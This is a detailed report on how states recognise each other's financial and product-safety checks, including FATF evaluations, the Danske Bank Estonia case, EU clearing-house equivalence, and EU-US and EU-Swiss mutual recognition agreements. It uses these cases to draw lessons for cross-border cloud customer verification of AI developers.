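Banks from countries missing from the old list normally went through the full check, and the strictest member states did not let firms decide otherwise. If a country is missing from the high-risk list, its banks get an ordinary check, which the firm can make lighter or stricter depending on what it finds.

| Mistake | List of equivalent countries | List of high-risk countries |
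|---|---|---|
| A country is on the list but shouldn't be | Firms skip checks they need, and criminals can use the gap | Honest customers face extra questions and delays |
| A country should be on the list but isn't | Its banks and their EU partners pay for unnecessary checks | Firms do an ordinary check where they need a stricter one |

The most damaging of these mistakes is to trust a country that doesn't deserve it. Much of the harm falls on the victims of the crimes, but a bank may also suffer if its supervisor thinks it should have noticed the warning signs. Leaving a dangerous country off the high-risk list is less damaging because the ordinary check still offers some protection.

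The high-risk list is therefore safer for the state that publishes it, but it saves nobody any work. If Japan published a list of countries with poor cloud supervision and Norway was not on it, the Singaporean AI developer would still have to prove its identity again in Japan. Only a list of trusted countries could spare the developer the second check, and Japan would then bear the risk of having misjudged Norway.

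### How FATF evaluates a country

Both EU lists draw on FATF's *mutual evaluations*, in which experts from other governments examine a country's system. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and FATF's regional partner bodies use the same method, according to a FATF handout.

The country first sends the assessors its laws and other evidence. The assessors then visit, usually for about two weeks, and interview ministries, supervisors, police and private firms. After the country comments on their draft, FATF's members discuss the report, adopt it and publish it.

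The report rates a country's *technical compliance* and *effectiveness*. Technical compliance is whether the country's laws and institutions meet each of the 40 Recommendations, rated as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Effectiveness is whether the system works in practice. Assessors judge it against 11 outcomes and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A country could do well on technical compliance by requiring banks to identify beneficial owners, but badly on effectiveness because its banks write down whatever name the customer gives them.

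FATF began to rate effectiveness separately only in 2013. For the equivalence list, EU governments used evaluations that followed an older method, which gave each Recommendation a single rating and made it harder to tell good law from good practice. British industry guidance from 2008, which McCluskey quotes, said that equivalence rested on the existence of legislation rather than "what actually happens in practice".

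After an evaluation, the country reports on its progress. Russia did so in June of 2010, 2011 and 2012, so it was still addressing the findings of its 2008 evaluation while EU banks could treat it as equivalent. FATF may place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, where FATF calls on other countries to apply stricter checks and sometimes countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings.

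### Good laws with weak results

By 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put FATF's Recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), a summary of FATF's April 2022 overview. Many still struggled to act on those laws, for example by prosecuting large cross-border cases or stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies.

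The gap was much wider for beneficial ownership. About 52 percent of countries had the necessary laws, but only 9 percent got effective results, as Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* notes. Even if every country with effective results also had adequate laws, that leaves:

(52 − 9) ÷ 52 = 83 percent

of the countries with adequate laws short of the mark. A government that compared only legal texts before accepting foreign ownership checks would usually be trusting a system that FATF thought did not work well enough.

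A newer figure comes from a consultancy, which is a weaker source. Comsure's *What Countries Are Equivalent to Jersey for AML/CFT/CPF Purposes* (2026) reports that 98 percent of evaluated countries and territories had low or moderate effectiveness on outcome IO4. In the evaluation round that began in 2013, IO4 measured how well banks and other firms carried out customer checks and related duties. Jersey still uses its own equivalence test. By Comsure's reading, only three places pass, and neighbouring Guernsey isn't one of them.

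These ratings are limited evidence about any one check. An evaluation describes a whole country on the dates of the visit, and a bank can be more careful than its country's rating suggests, or less careful, as Danske Bank was.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The Tallinn branch of Denmark's Danske Bank operated under EU money-laundering rules that both Denmark and Estonia had agreed to apply. Neither country had to prove that its system was equivalent. The branch nevertheless handled a large volume of suspicious payments between 2007 and 2015, many for customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries.

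An investigation that the bank commissioned, published in 2018, found that a total of about €200 billion had passed through the accounts of some 10,000 non-resident customers. Nobody has established how much of it was criminal. The branch often did not know who really owned or controlled these customers, which a basic customer check should have revealed.

The Danish FSA oversaw the governance of the whole group, while Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, oversaw the branch's compliance with money-laundering rules. They had divided the work this way since 2007, according to the Danish FSA's *Comment re. Estonia* (2019). Finantsinspektsioon inspected the branch in 2007, 2009 and 2014. In 2015, it ordered the bank to correct its controls, and the bank closed the department that served foreign customers.

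The supervisors later disagreed about who should have stopped the payments. In its report of January 2019, the Danish FSA argued that Finantsinspektsioon had the power to act as soon as it found the violations in 2014, without waiting for Denmark. It added that it had answered every inquiry from Estonia, and one from the Russian central bank. The Danish FSA did not assess compliance with money-laundering rules when it examined the bank's management, because it considered this Estonia's job, as it explains in *Danske Bank's management and governance in relation to the AML case*.

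Finantsinspektsioon replied that EU banking law allowed the Danes to inspect the branch themselves if they gave notice, and that it would have welcomed such a visit. It also said that EU law had not allocated these responsibilities properly until the Fourth Directive, according to ERR News' *Estonian financial supervision authority rejects blame in Danske case*. In February 2019 it ordered the bank to stop operating in Estonia, and Finantsinspektsioon's chairman accused the Danish supervisor of having "handled the bank softly" (Finantsinspektsioon).

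Both authorities were defending their own records, so neither account is impartial. The European Banking Authority began investigating both that month (EU Reporter, *European Banking Authority opens investigation into Estonia and Danish anti-money laundering supervisors*, 2019). It closed the case in April 2019 after its board, made up largely of national supervisors, rejected a proposal to find a breach of EU law.

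The case weakens the assumption that common rules are enough, though it can't show how often supervisors fail each other. Many branches in the EU have presumably operated under the same division of work without a scandal. But Denmark and Estonia had the same directive, regular contact and an EU authority above them, and each could still believe that the other was responsible for acting. A Japanese cloud company with a branch in Norway could leave the two governments in a similar position, because Norway would inspect the branch's customer files while Japan would supervise the company that decides how much to spend on checking them.

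## European Union equivalence decisions in finance

The EU gave up its list of countries with equivalent anti-money-laundering rules, but it still makes equivalence decisions in other parts of finance. EU financial law provides for them in around 40 areas, according to CDE Almería's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries*. A decision normally covers one country's rules for one kind of business, so the EU can recognise a country's rules for clearing houses but not its rules for stock exchanges.

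The EU's decisions on clearing houses show most clearly how the process works. The EU negotiated at length with the United States, whose rules differed from its own, and issued a series of temporary decisions for the United Kingdom, whose rules were almost the same.

### What a clearing house does

Suppose a Spanish bank and a US bank sign a contract under which one pays the other when interest rates rise. If the bank that owes money fails, the other may never get paid. A *clearing house*, also called a central counterparty, removes this risk by replacing their contract with two new ones, one between each bank and the clearing house.

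The clearing house protects itself by collecting money from its members (De Houwer and De Smet, 2025, *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third-Country Central Counterparties*). Members pay *initial margin* when a contract starts, and more if prices move against them. They also pay into a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house first uses that member's margin and contribution. If those run out, it uses some of its own money and then the other members' contributions.

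After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments called for more derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) to go through clearing houses. This reduced the danger of a single bank failing but made a clearing house's failure more dangerous. An EU bank that uses a clearing house in Chicago depends on US rules to keep the clearing house solvent.

### From a country's rules to a single firm

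Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012, a foreign clearing house can serve EU members only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) recognises it. ESMA can do so only after the European Commission has found the home country's system equivalent. The Commission applies three tests:

- clearing houses there must follow legally binding rules equivalent to EMIR's
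- the country must supervise them and enforce those rules effectively and continuously
- the country must have an effective equivalent system for recognising foreign clearing houses

De Houwer and De Smet describe the third test as a way to secure access to foreign markets for EU clearing houses, and it has little to do with safety. Equivalence decisions are normally unilateral, but here EU law requires the other country to offer similar treatment in return.

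ESMA may first compare the foreign rules with the EU's and give the Commission technical advice. The Commission then considers whether the foreign rules achieve the same result, even if they do it differently, and member states vote on its draft decision in a committee.

After an equivalence decision, ESMA decides whether to recognise each clearing house. It checks that the clearing house is authorised in its home country and that the supervisor there makes it follow the rules. ESMA also needs a cooperation agreement with that supervisor, covering information exchange, coordinated supervision and emergencies. A clearing house based in a country that the EU lists as a high money-laundering risk can't be recognised and can therefore be shut out of the EU market, even if its own finances are sound.

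A recognised clearing house normally follows only its home country's rules. Since a 2019 reform, however, a clearing house that is important to the stability of the EU's financial system falls into "Tier 2" and must also comply with EMIR and accept supervision by ESMA. De Houwer and De Smet name two Tier 2 clearing houses, LCH Limited and ICE Clear Europe, both in the United Kingdom. They count 23 jurisdictions with an equivalence decision for clearing houses.

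Some countries changed their laws to get an equivalence decision. Switzerland revised its rules in 2013, partly to match the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), and its central bank said readers should interpret the new provisions in light of the EU's.

### The 2016 settlement with the United States

The United States was a harder case. The Commission received ESMA's advice on US clearing houses in September 2013. Talks with the United States were still under way when the Commission approved Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore in October 2014 and five more countries in November 2015, according to Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR*.

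The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises most US derivatives, negotiated for the US. It and the European Commission announced a deal on 10 February 2016 in *Common approach for transatlantic CCPs* (2016). Jonathan Hill, the EU commissioner, said the deal had taken more than three years of discussion. De Houwer and De Smet put the negotiations at about four years.

Both sides faced a deadline of 21 June 2016, when EU law would start requiring firms to clear certain interest rate contracts through an authorised or recognised clearing house. Without an equivalence decision, US clearing houses could not have cleared these contracts in Europe, and EU firms would probably have left them to avoid higher capital charges, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2016).

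The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* followed on 15 March 2016. It found most of the US rules equivalent but identified three gaps.

| Subject | EU rule | US rule | Condition for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of price movement that margin on exchange-traded contracts must cover | Two | One | Two, for contracts that members hold for themselves |
| Sudden jumps in margin during a crisis | One of three safeguards | No specific requirement | A safeguard equivalent to one of the three |
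| Failures that the clearing house must be able to survive | The two members to which it is most exposed | For some clearing houses, only the largest | The two members to which it is most exposed |

The first gap shows how the Commission decided whether a difference mattered. If a member fails, the clearing house needs time to sell or transfer the member's contracts, and prices can move further in two days than in one. The likely movement grows roughly with the square root of time, by a common approximation, so two-day margin is about √2 (1.41) times one-day margin.

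US rules also required clearing houses to collect margin on clients' contracts *gross*, meaning for each client separately. EU clearing houses could collect it *net*, after subtracting one client's position from another's. Suppose a broker has one client that has bought 100 contracts and another that has sold 80, and one-day margin is $1,000 a contract:

US: (100 + 80) × $1,000 = $180,000

EU: (100 − 80) × $1,410 = $28,200

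The Commission concluded that gross collection made up for the shorter period, so it set no condition for clients' contracts. For members' own contracts, collection was net under both systems, so nothing made up for the period being a day shorter.

This reasoning depends on clients holding opposite positions. If both clients had bought, the broker would have 180 contracts either way, and the US clearing house would collect $180,000 while the EU one would collect $253,800. A real broker's clients will usually hold a mixture of positions, so the Commission's conclusion was reasonable on average, but it would not be true for every broker.

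A clearing house that wanted EU recognition had to put the stricter EU standards in its own internal rules, so the United States did not have to change its regulations to close the gaps. The internal rules are legally binding once the CFTC approves them, and the CFTC can fine a clearing house that breaks them or revoke its authorisation. ESMA checks that the rules contain the EU standards before it recognises the clearing house. Recognition was open only to clearing houses that the United States considered important to its financial system or that had volunteered for the same enhanced rules.

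The conditions don't cover certain US agricultural contracts. The Commission considered their risk to EU firms negligible, because most users were US businesses with few links to the rest of the financial system. The joint statement also mentioned how much the contracts mattered to US farmers and ranchers, so politics may have made this exception easier to grant.

A host state could use a similar condition for cloud customer checks. Norway could keep its 25 percent ownership threshold, and a Norwegian provider that wanted Japan to accept its checks could write Japan's 10 percent threshold into its procedures. The provider's file would then include the 20 percent investor from the earlier example. This would work only if Norwegian law let the supervisor approve those procedures and punish the provider for ignoring them.

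### The US method: one requirement at a time

The United States carried out its part of the agreement a day after the Commission's decision, when the CFTC issued its *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2016). The EU recognises US clearing houses, but the CFTC still requires an EU clearing house that wants US customers to register with it. The clearing house can meet certain US requirements by complying with the corresponding EU rules, which the CFTC calls *substituted compliance*.

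The CFTC compared individual requirements in four areas: financial resources, risk management, settlement, and what happens when a member fails. It could therefore accept part of an area and leave the rest under US law. For example, it found most EU rules on failing members comparable but made no such finding for the US requirement to have a written default management plan. It also kept its requirement for quarterly financial reports, but let EU firms use international accounting standards if they periodically reconciled the figures with US standards.

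An EU applicant also had less paperwork because it could reuse material it had already given its home supervisor. The CFTC would accept copies of some documents, such as articles of incorporation and agreements with settlement banks, if the supervisor confirmed that it found the originals acceptable.

The CFTC kept its right to inspect EU clearing houses but generally favoured joint examinations, which its staff had already carried out with the Bank of England. Staff also gave limited relief from US rules for parts of these firms' business outside the United States (CFTC press release, 2016). The 2024 US cloud proposal included no comparable relief for foreign resellers' local customers.

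| | EU equivalence | US substituted compliance |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator compares | The foreign system as a whole, by its results | Each requirement |
| What happens to a gap | The Commission sets a condition or refuses equivalence | The US requirement continues to apply |
| Who supervises the foreign firm | Its home supervisor, plus ESMA for Tier 2 | Its home supervisor and the CFTC |

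In practice the two methods were more alike than this comparison suggests. CFTC commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo supported the settlement but complained that both sides had insisted on comparing rules line by line, which made the process "needlessly circuitous and uncertain". De Houwer and De Smet also found that the Commission demanded near-identical financial safeguards, despite its stated focus on results. The EU later borrowed from the US method. Since the 2019 reform, a Tier 2 clearing house can ask for an assessment of whether following its home rules satisfies particular EMIR requirements, a procedure that ESMA calls "comparable compliance".

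Comparing requirements seems to suit customer checks because each check establishes separate facts. Japan could accept the Norwegian provider's findings on a company's registration and directors but not on its ownership. The customer would then answer one extra question instead of starting again.

Neither method gives much evidence of whether the foreign rules work. The Commission's decision describes the CFTC's examinations and penalties but not their results. The CFTC relied on the published EU rules and assumed that member states applied them as written. FATF's evaluations show how risky that assumption can be for customer checks. It was safer for clearing houses, at least those the CFTC already knew, such as one in London that the UK and US had jointly supervised since 2001.

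### Credit ratings: a withdrawal that cost little

The Commission can end an equivalence decision by repealing it or, if it is temporary, by letting it expire. Its first repeals, in July 2019, concerned credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts.

In 2012, the Commission found the rules for credit rating agencies in nine countries and territories equivalent to the EU's. In 2019, it repealed its decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore and confirmed those for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission implementing decisions on CRA Regulation equivalence* (2019).

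The cause appears to have been a change in the EU's own rules. According to A&O Shearman's *EU credit rating equivalence decisions repealed*, the Commission had made the original decisions under an earlier version of those rules. The five countries may therefore have lost their status without weakening their own laws, because they had not strengthened them as the EU had.

The agencies had about seven weeks' notice. The draft repeals were public by 11 June, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission Updates Credit Rating Agencies Regulation Equivalence Decisions* (2019), and the Commission adopted them on 29 July.

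The direct harm was probably small, because only agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States had used their countries' equivalent status to obtain ESMA's certification. Singapore's agencies reached EU customers by *endorsement*, in which an agency registered in the EU takes responsibility for a foreign rating. They could continue to do so, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners told its clients in *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019). Because endorsement remained available, nobody had to stop trading when the equivalence route closed. Endorsement resembles reliance between banks, since a local firm answers for the foreign firm's work.

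People worried more about the decision's wider implications. MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019) quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, telling the Financial Times that the decision set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence". *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019), by the derivatives industry association FIA, reported fears about what the repeals meant for British firms after Brexit.

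### Swiss stock exchanges: a permission that expired

Earlier in 2019, the EU had also let some temporary permissions for Switzerland lapse, according to BIIA's *Credit rating agencies in Singapore not impacted by EU Commission removal*. The best known covered Swiss stock exchanges. Commentators generally attribute the lapse to a political cause, slow progress on a wider agreement between the EU and Switzerland, rather than to a fault in the exchanges' rules.

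The end date gave firms some notice, but they could not know whether the EU would extend the permission. The effect of losing it is hard to judge because Switzerland responded by stopping trading venues in the EU from dealing in Swiss shares. This sent business back to the Swiss exchanges and moved some of the disruption to traders and venues in the EU. Swiss clearing houses kept their separate equivalence decision.

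### UK clearing houses: three temporary decisions

When the United Kingdom left the EU, its clearing houses had a stronger case for equivalence than any other country's. The United Kingdom had copied EMIR into its own law, and the Bank of England continued to supervise the same firms. The Commission nevertheless granted equivalence only for limited periods.

| Decision adopted | Days before the existing arrangement ended | Decision expires |
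|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 101 | 30 June 2022 |
| 8 February 2022 | 142 | 30 June 2025 |
| 30 January 2025 | 151 | 30 June 2028 |

The third decision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), was still in force in July 2026. It covers only clearing houses that were already authorised at the end of 2020, so a new UK competitor would not benefit. ESMA must have immediate and continuing access to information about these clearing houses. The Commission can change, suspend or revoke the decision at any time, and may review it if UK authorities fail to cooperate or if their actions promote what the Commission considers unfair competition.

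The Commission's main reason for the time limits was the concentration of risk in London. One UK clearing house handled more than 90 percent of the centrally cleared euro interest rate contracts that banks arrange outside exchanges. In a crisis, EU authorities would depend on a foreign supervisor to protect a market central to their own economy. But the Commission also wanted to build up clearing businesses inside the EU, and each extension gave those businesses time to grow. The regulatory and industrial motives are hard to separate because moving business from London to EU clearing houses would serve both.

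A 2024 EU law requires many firms to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses and to clear some trades there. The latest expiry date leaves time to see whether this reduces the EU's dependence on London. ESMA had until 25 June 2026 to assess the effect, and the Commission then had six months to write its own report.

UK clearing houses have kept their access under the temporary decisions so far, so the main burdens are uncertainty and the work of preparing for a possible loss of access. Five months' notice of an extension is short for a bank whose interest rate contracts may run for decades. EU banks also opposed the plan to move clearing out of London because they expected it to raise their costs. In an assessment that the Commission cited in its 2022 decision, ESMA had concluded that the costs of ending recognition of the main UK services would outweigh the benefits at that point.

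### Leverage and the freedom to withdraw

Critics object that a country can meet all the criteria and still not receive an equivalence decision. In 2016 Stefan Hoffmann of the Swiss Bankers Association told a British House of Lords committee that the result depended partly on the political mood. He said that meeting the criteria gave a country no right to equivalence, so "you really depend on the mercy, so to speak, of the Commission".

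De Houwer and De Smet broadly agree, arguing that the Commission uses equivalence decisions to spread EU rules and to pursue aims only loosely connected with financial stability. The Commission says that it may consider a country's wider policy priorities. Companies have little chance of overturning its decisions in court because its discretion is broad. EMIR allows the Commission to publish the criteria it will apply, which would make its decisions easier to predict, but the Commission had not done so when De Houwer and De Smet wrote.

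The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) sets out the Commission's position and was published on the day it repealed the credit rating decisions. The Commission regards equivalence primarily as a way to manage risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019). Laws and markets change, so a finding that was right when made can later expose the EU to new risks, and the Commission therefore wants to remain free to review its decisions. It also expects stronger safeguards from countries with a large effect on EU markets, which helps to explain why it treated London more cautiously than smaller centres.

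This defence fits the credit rating repeals well. An authority that could never withdraw a decision would have to be extremely cautious about making one. The defence fits the Swiss case badly, because letting a permission lapse over an unrelated negotiation doesn't make investors safer. It partly fits the UK decisions, since relying on one foreign clearing house is dangerous even when its rules are identical to the EU's.

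The Commission could address part of the criticism without giving up its freedom to act. It could withdraw equivalence only for reasons connected with the rules or their enforcement and, except in an emergency, give firms a fixed period to adjust.

A state that recognised foreign cloud customer checks would probably have less leverage of this kind. If Japan withdrew its recognition of Norwegian checks, the Singaporean AI developer would have to prove its identity again, which might take a few weeks. It would not have to move its business to another country, as many customers of a London clearing house would. The damage would be greater if Japan made providers suspend customers until the new checks were complete, since this might interrupt a training run.

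## The EU-US and EU-Swiss agreements on product testing

A state that grants equivalence without an agreement can withdraw it on its own. In product testing, however, the European Union has signed agreements with the United States and Switzerland that oblige each side to accept the other's checks. Under the US agreement, a German laboratory can certify that a product meets US rules. Under the Swiss agreement, a Swiss certificate is valid in the EU because the two sides have equivalent rules.

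### How conformity assessment works

*Conformity assessment* means checking that a product, or the factory that makes it, complies with a rule. Manufacturers can do this themselves for some products. For others, the law requires an independent body to test a sample or inspect the factory and issue a certificate. A company that makes cordless phones might have to send one to a laboratory, which measures the radio signal and certifies that it stays within the legal limit.

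If the company exports the phone, the other country may demand a certificate from one of its own laboratories. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) lets the company use a laboratory at home instead. It has separate annexes for telecommunications equipment, *electromagnetic compatibility* (whether electrical equipment causes or suffers interference), electrical safety, recreational boats, drug factories and medical devices.

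The laboratory tests products against the importing side's rules. Neither side has to accept the other's standards, so the EU and the United States can keep different limits on radio signals.

### A German phone for the US market

The process starts with *designation*. For phones, Germany's economics ministry decides whether a German laboratory is competent, using international standards for testing bodies and the US rules on who may test.

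The next step is *listing*. The EU proposes the laboratory to the United States, which has 60 days to accept or oppose it. The United States can keep the laboratory off the list by presenting documented evidence against its competence, or by asking for 30 more days to examine such evidence.

Once the laboratory is on the list, it tests the phone against US limits and issues a certificate. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, must accept the result without further testing. The Commission can still assign the phone an identification number, and take the phone off the market if it turns out to break US rules. For US phones sold in Europe, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, designates laboratories that test against EU rules.

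The manufacturer avoids hiring a laboratory in the United States, but it may still have to pay for two sets of tests, because a phone sold in both markets has to meet both sets of limits.

The obligation doesn't cover laboratories in countries outside the agreement. If the EU accepts certificates from a Canadian laboratory, the United States does not have to accept them. Under a cloud agreement between Norway and Japan with the same clause, Japan would not have to accept Canadian customer checks just because Norway did.

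### Challenging and suspending a laboratory

If US officials discover that the German laboratory has been certifying phones without testing them properly, they can challenge it in writing, with objective reasons. The laboratory then gets a chance to reply or correct the problem, and the US and EU discuss the case in a joint committee for the sector. If they haven't settled it within 10 days of the challenge, it goes to the agreement's main Joint Committee. If that committee reaches no decision in another 10 days, the United States can insist that the laboratory be suspended, even if the EU disagrees.

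Either committee can order a new assessment of the laboratory. The authorities of the laboratory's home country normally carry it out, but the two sides can do it jointly where there is good reason.

Permanent removal from the list is harder. The laboratory has at least 30 days to respond, and if the EU defends it, the laboratory stays on the list while the committees consider a joint verification. But a suspension lasts until both sides agree on the laboratory's future status, so the United States could refuse its certificates indefinitely without removing it from the list.

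Certificates issued before a suspension or removal remain valid by default. A regulator can reject them on health, safety or environmental grounds, or because the product fails another requirement. The same default would be useful for cloud customers. If Japan suspended a Norwegian provider, an AI developer that the provider had already checked could continue a training run in Japan. Japan would probably want an exception if it had suspended the provider for recording false owners.

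Each side can also suspend its obligations for a whole sector if it loses access to the other's market because the other has broken the agreement. Either can end the agreement, or one annex, with six months' notice.

### Why telecommunications worked and electrical safety did not

| Sector | What the other side would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility | Test reports and certificates from listed laboratories | In use, with new laboratories still joining the list in 2018 |
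| Electrical safety | In the US, certificates from European laboratories; in the EU, US test reports when someone challenged a product | The EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Drug factories | Inspection reports from the other side's authorities | Stalled until a new annex in 2017; complete for human medicines in July 2019 |

The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 62/2018* (2018) added laboratories for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility twenty years after the agreement. This suggests that companies still found the arrangement useful, although it doesn't show how many products were tested under it.

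The 1998 annex on electrical safety failed because of a dispute over who would inspect the laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, recognises the laboratories that may certify electrical equipment for workplaces. The annex would have given listed European laboratories the same status. OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities to visit the laboratories, and then normally accept or reject each one within 120 business days.

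The European Commission (2003) complained that OSHA had refused to follow this procedure and had insisted that only it could assess the laboratories on site. After many consultations, the EU suspended its own obligations through the *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (Council of the European Union, 2003).

That is the EU's account, but the annex itself gave reason to expect trouble, because it committed OSHA only to "consider" changes in regulations and legislation that the agreement might need. The United States had therefore promised to rely on foreign inspectors before settling whether OSHA had suitable rules for doing so.

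The European Commission later suggested letting manufacturers of some electrical products declare their own compliance. OSHA asked for public comments on this idea in October 2008 (OSHA, 2010). The change would have removed the need for independent laboratories and the dispute about who should inspect them, but OSHA appears not to have adopted it.

The failure could have kept the telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility annexes from becoming fully operational, because the original text first required the two sides to accept a representative number of laboratories for electrical safety. The US Trade Representative's list, *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, includes an amendment to the transitional arrangements for both annexes. The amendment probably removed this condition, since the annexes went into operation anyway.

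### How the United States audited 28 drug inspectorates

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they follow *good manufacturing practice*, the rules on matters such as hygiene, raw materials, record-keeping and testing. An annex to the 1998 agreement gave the two sides three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent, but they never fully implemented it. In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to recognise foreign inspections, and the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) later set out a new annex.

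The United States had to assess the authorities of all 28 countries then in the EU, because EU law leaves each country some discretion over how it runs inspections, while the EU had to assess only one US agency. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how these assessments worked.

The EU already audited its national inspectorates, and in September 2014 it invited the FDA to watch. The audits used 78 indicators, and the auditors followed each authority's inspectors into a drug factory. The FDA then did its own review. Each authority had to send it:

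- the report of an audit that the FDA had been able to observe
- four of its factory inspection reports
- training records for the inspectors who had done those inspections
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- its procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports
- an inventory of the drug factories it supervised

The FDA judged each authority on seven criteria, including its legal powers, its resources and whether its inspectors could recognise practices that might harm patients. An authority's procedures did not have to match the FDA's.

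The FDA had 70 days for each assessment, starting when it received a translation of the documents, and it assigned two teams to the work. At that pace, 28 assessments would take:

28 ÷ 2 × 70 = 980 days

That is about two years and eight months, not counting the earlier audits or the translation. The FDA recognised the first eight authorities on 1 November 2017 and met every later deadline in the schedule. It recognised the last, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, as the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) confirms.

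Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the whole assessment took five years. It ended more than 20 years after the original agreement.

The deadline of 15 July 2019 may have helped, because the annex would have ended if the FDA had received complete documents on time and still not finished by then. The two sides also withheld an exemption from batch retesting until the FDA had recognised every EU authority. Since 11 July 2019, companies that import US-made human medicines into the EU have not had to retest a batch if the manufacturer tested it in the United States and supplies a certificate.

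The EU finished assessing the FDA in mid-2017. Britain's medicines regulator had agreed to lead the EU team, according to *MRA*, a news item from ECA Academy, a training organisation for the drug industry. After Britain left the EU, it needed its own agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2021.

### What the two drug regulators accept from each other

Accepting an inspection report means relying on its factual findings. Suppose an Italian inspector finds dirty equipment in an Italian factory. The FDA can use that finding without sending anyone to Italy, but it decides under US law whether to act against the factory. Heim and colleagues made a similar distinction for cloud companies between verifying a customer and restricting its access.

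The FDA can reject a report that is inconsistent or inadequate, or ask the Italian authority to explain it. It can also carry out its own inspection of the factory after notifying the authority in writing, though this should be exceptional. ECA Academy's *FDA remains active in Europe* reports that the FDA still inspects European factories, sometimes unannounced. These visits don't necessarily duplicate European ones, because the agreement mainly covers routine inspections and the FDA often inspects for other reasons, such as an application to sell a new drug. The FDA says that duplicate routine inspections have become the exception, but it doesn't give a figure.

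To keep its recognition, an EU authority must undergo an audit every five to six years. The FDA can observe the audit, and may do its own if six years pass without one. Either side can suspend recognition of an authority by giving written reasons, without waiting for a committee.

The arrangement took several more years to cover veterinary drugs. The FDA recognised 16 EU countries' authorities for these drugs in May 2023 and the rest on 29 May 2026. Human vaccines were still not covered in June 2026.

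The duty to accept reports covers only factories in the inspecting authority's own territory. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections elsewhere, such as in India, but they decide case by case. The earlier cloud example resembles this optional arrangement, because the Norwegian provider would be checking a company from Singapore. Japan might be more willing to accept Norwegian checks of Norwegian companies, because a Norwegian provider or supervisor can more easily examine their registers and owners.

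### How Swiss medical devices lost recognition

The EU-Swiss agreement covers 20 product categories and about two-thirds of the two sides' trade in industrial goods by value, according to Swiss government figures in cash.ch's *Schweizer Maschinenbauer drohen höhere Hürden zum EU-Markt*. Until May 2021, the agreement let Swiss manufacturers sell medical devices in the EU with a certificate from a Swiss testing body.

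Recognition depended on both sides having equivalent rules. On 26 May 2021 a new EU regulation on medical devices replaced the directives that the agreement referred to, and the two sides had not updated the agreement to include it. Mutual recognition for devices under the new regulation stopped the same day. European Commission's *Status of the EU-Switzerland Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA) for Medical Devices* (2021) set out what Swiss manufacturers had to do:

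- get new medium-risk and high-risk devices certified by a testing body in the EU
- replace existing certificates from Swiss testing bodies, which were no longer valid in the EU
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU
- follow the EU's registration and labelling rules for foreign manufacturers

Devices for testing samples such as blood lost recognition a year later, when a separate EU regulation took effect.

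The Commission refused to fully update the EU-Swiss agreement because Switzerland had not agreed to a wider treaty on how it should follow and interpret EU market rules, settle disputes and limit state aid. It argued that companies with access to the EU's market should compete under the same conditions, and did not claim that Swiss testing bodies had become less competent. But its position made technical recognition depend on a much larger negotiation, as also seems to have happened with the Swiss stock exchanges.

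In March 2021 the EU offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides didn't agree in time. Switzerland then accepted EU-certified devices on its own, partly to protect its supply. It required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative and register with Swissmedic, its medicines and devices regulator. According to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*, the agency also lost its place in the EU's network for monitoring devices. The Swiss authorities therefore had less information about problems with the devices they accepted.

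The industry association Swiss Medtech estimates the additional cost at 300 million francs a year. The association has an interest in the matter, but the need for representatives, new labels and new certificates makes a substantial cost plausible.

### The Swiss position in 2026

Switzerland and the EU signed a new package of agreements on 2 March 2026, and the Swiss government sent it to parliament on 13 March (Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Health agreement Switzerland–EU*). The package would restore recognition for medical devices. It first needs approval from parliament and, if there is a referendum, from Swiss voters (Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland*). Swissinfo expected a vote in 2027 and considered the outcome uncertain (*Швейцария и ЕС подписали 3-й пакет секторальных соглашений*, 2026).

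Devices still lacked recognition in November 2026, and makers of certain high-risk machines risked losing it too. The Swiss and Commission presidents had agreed that their officials would discuss the problem, but the EU still linked any update of the agreement to the new package taking effect.

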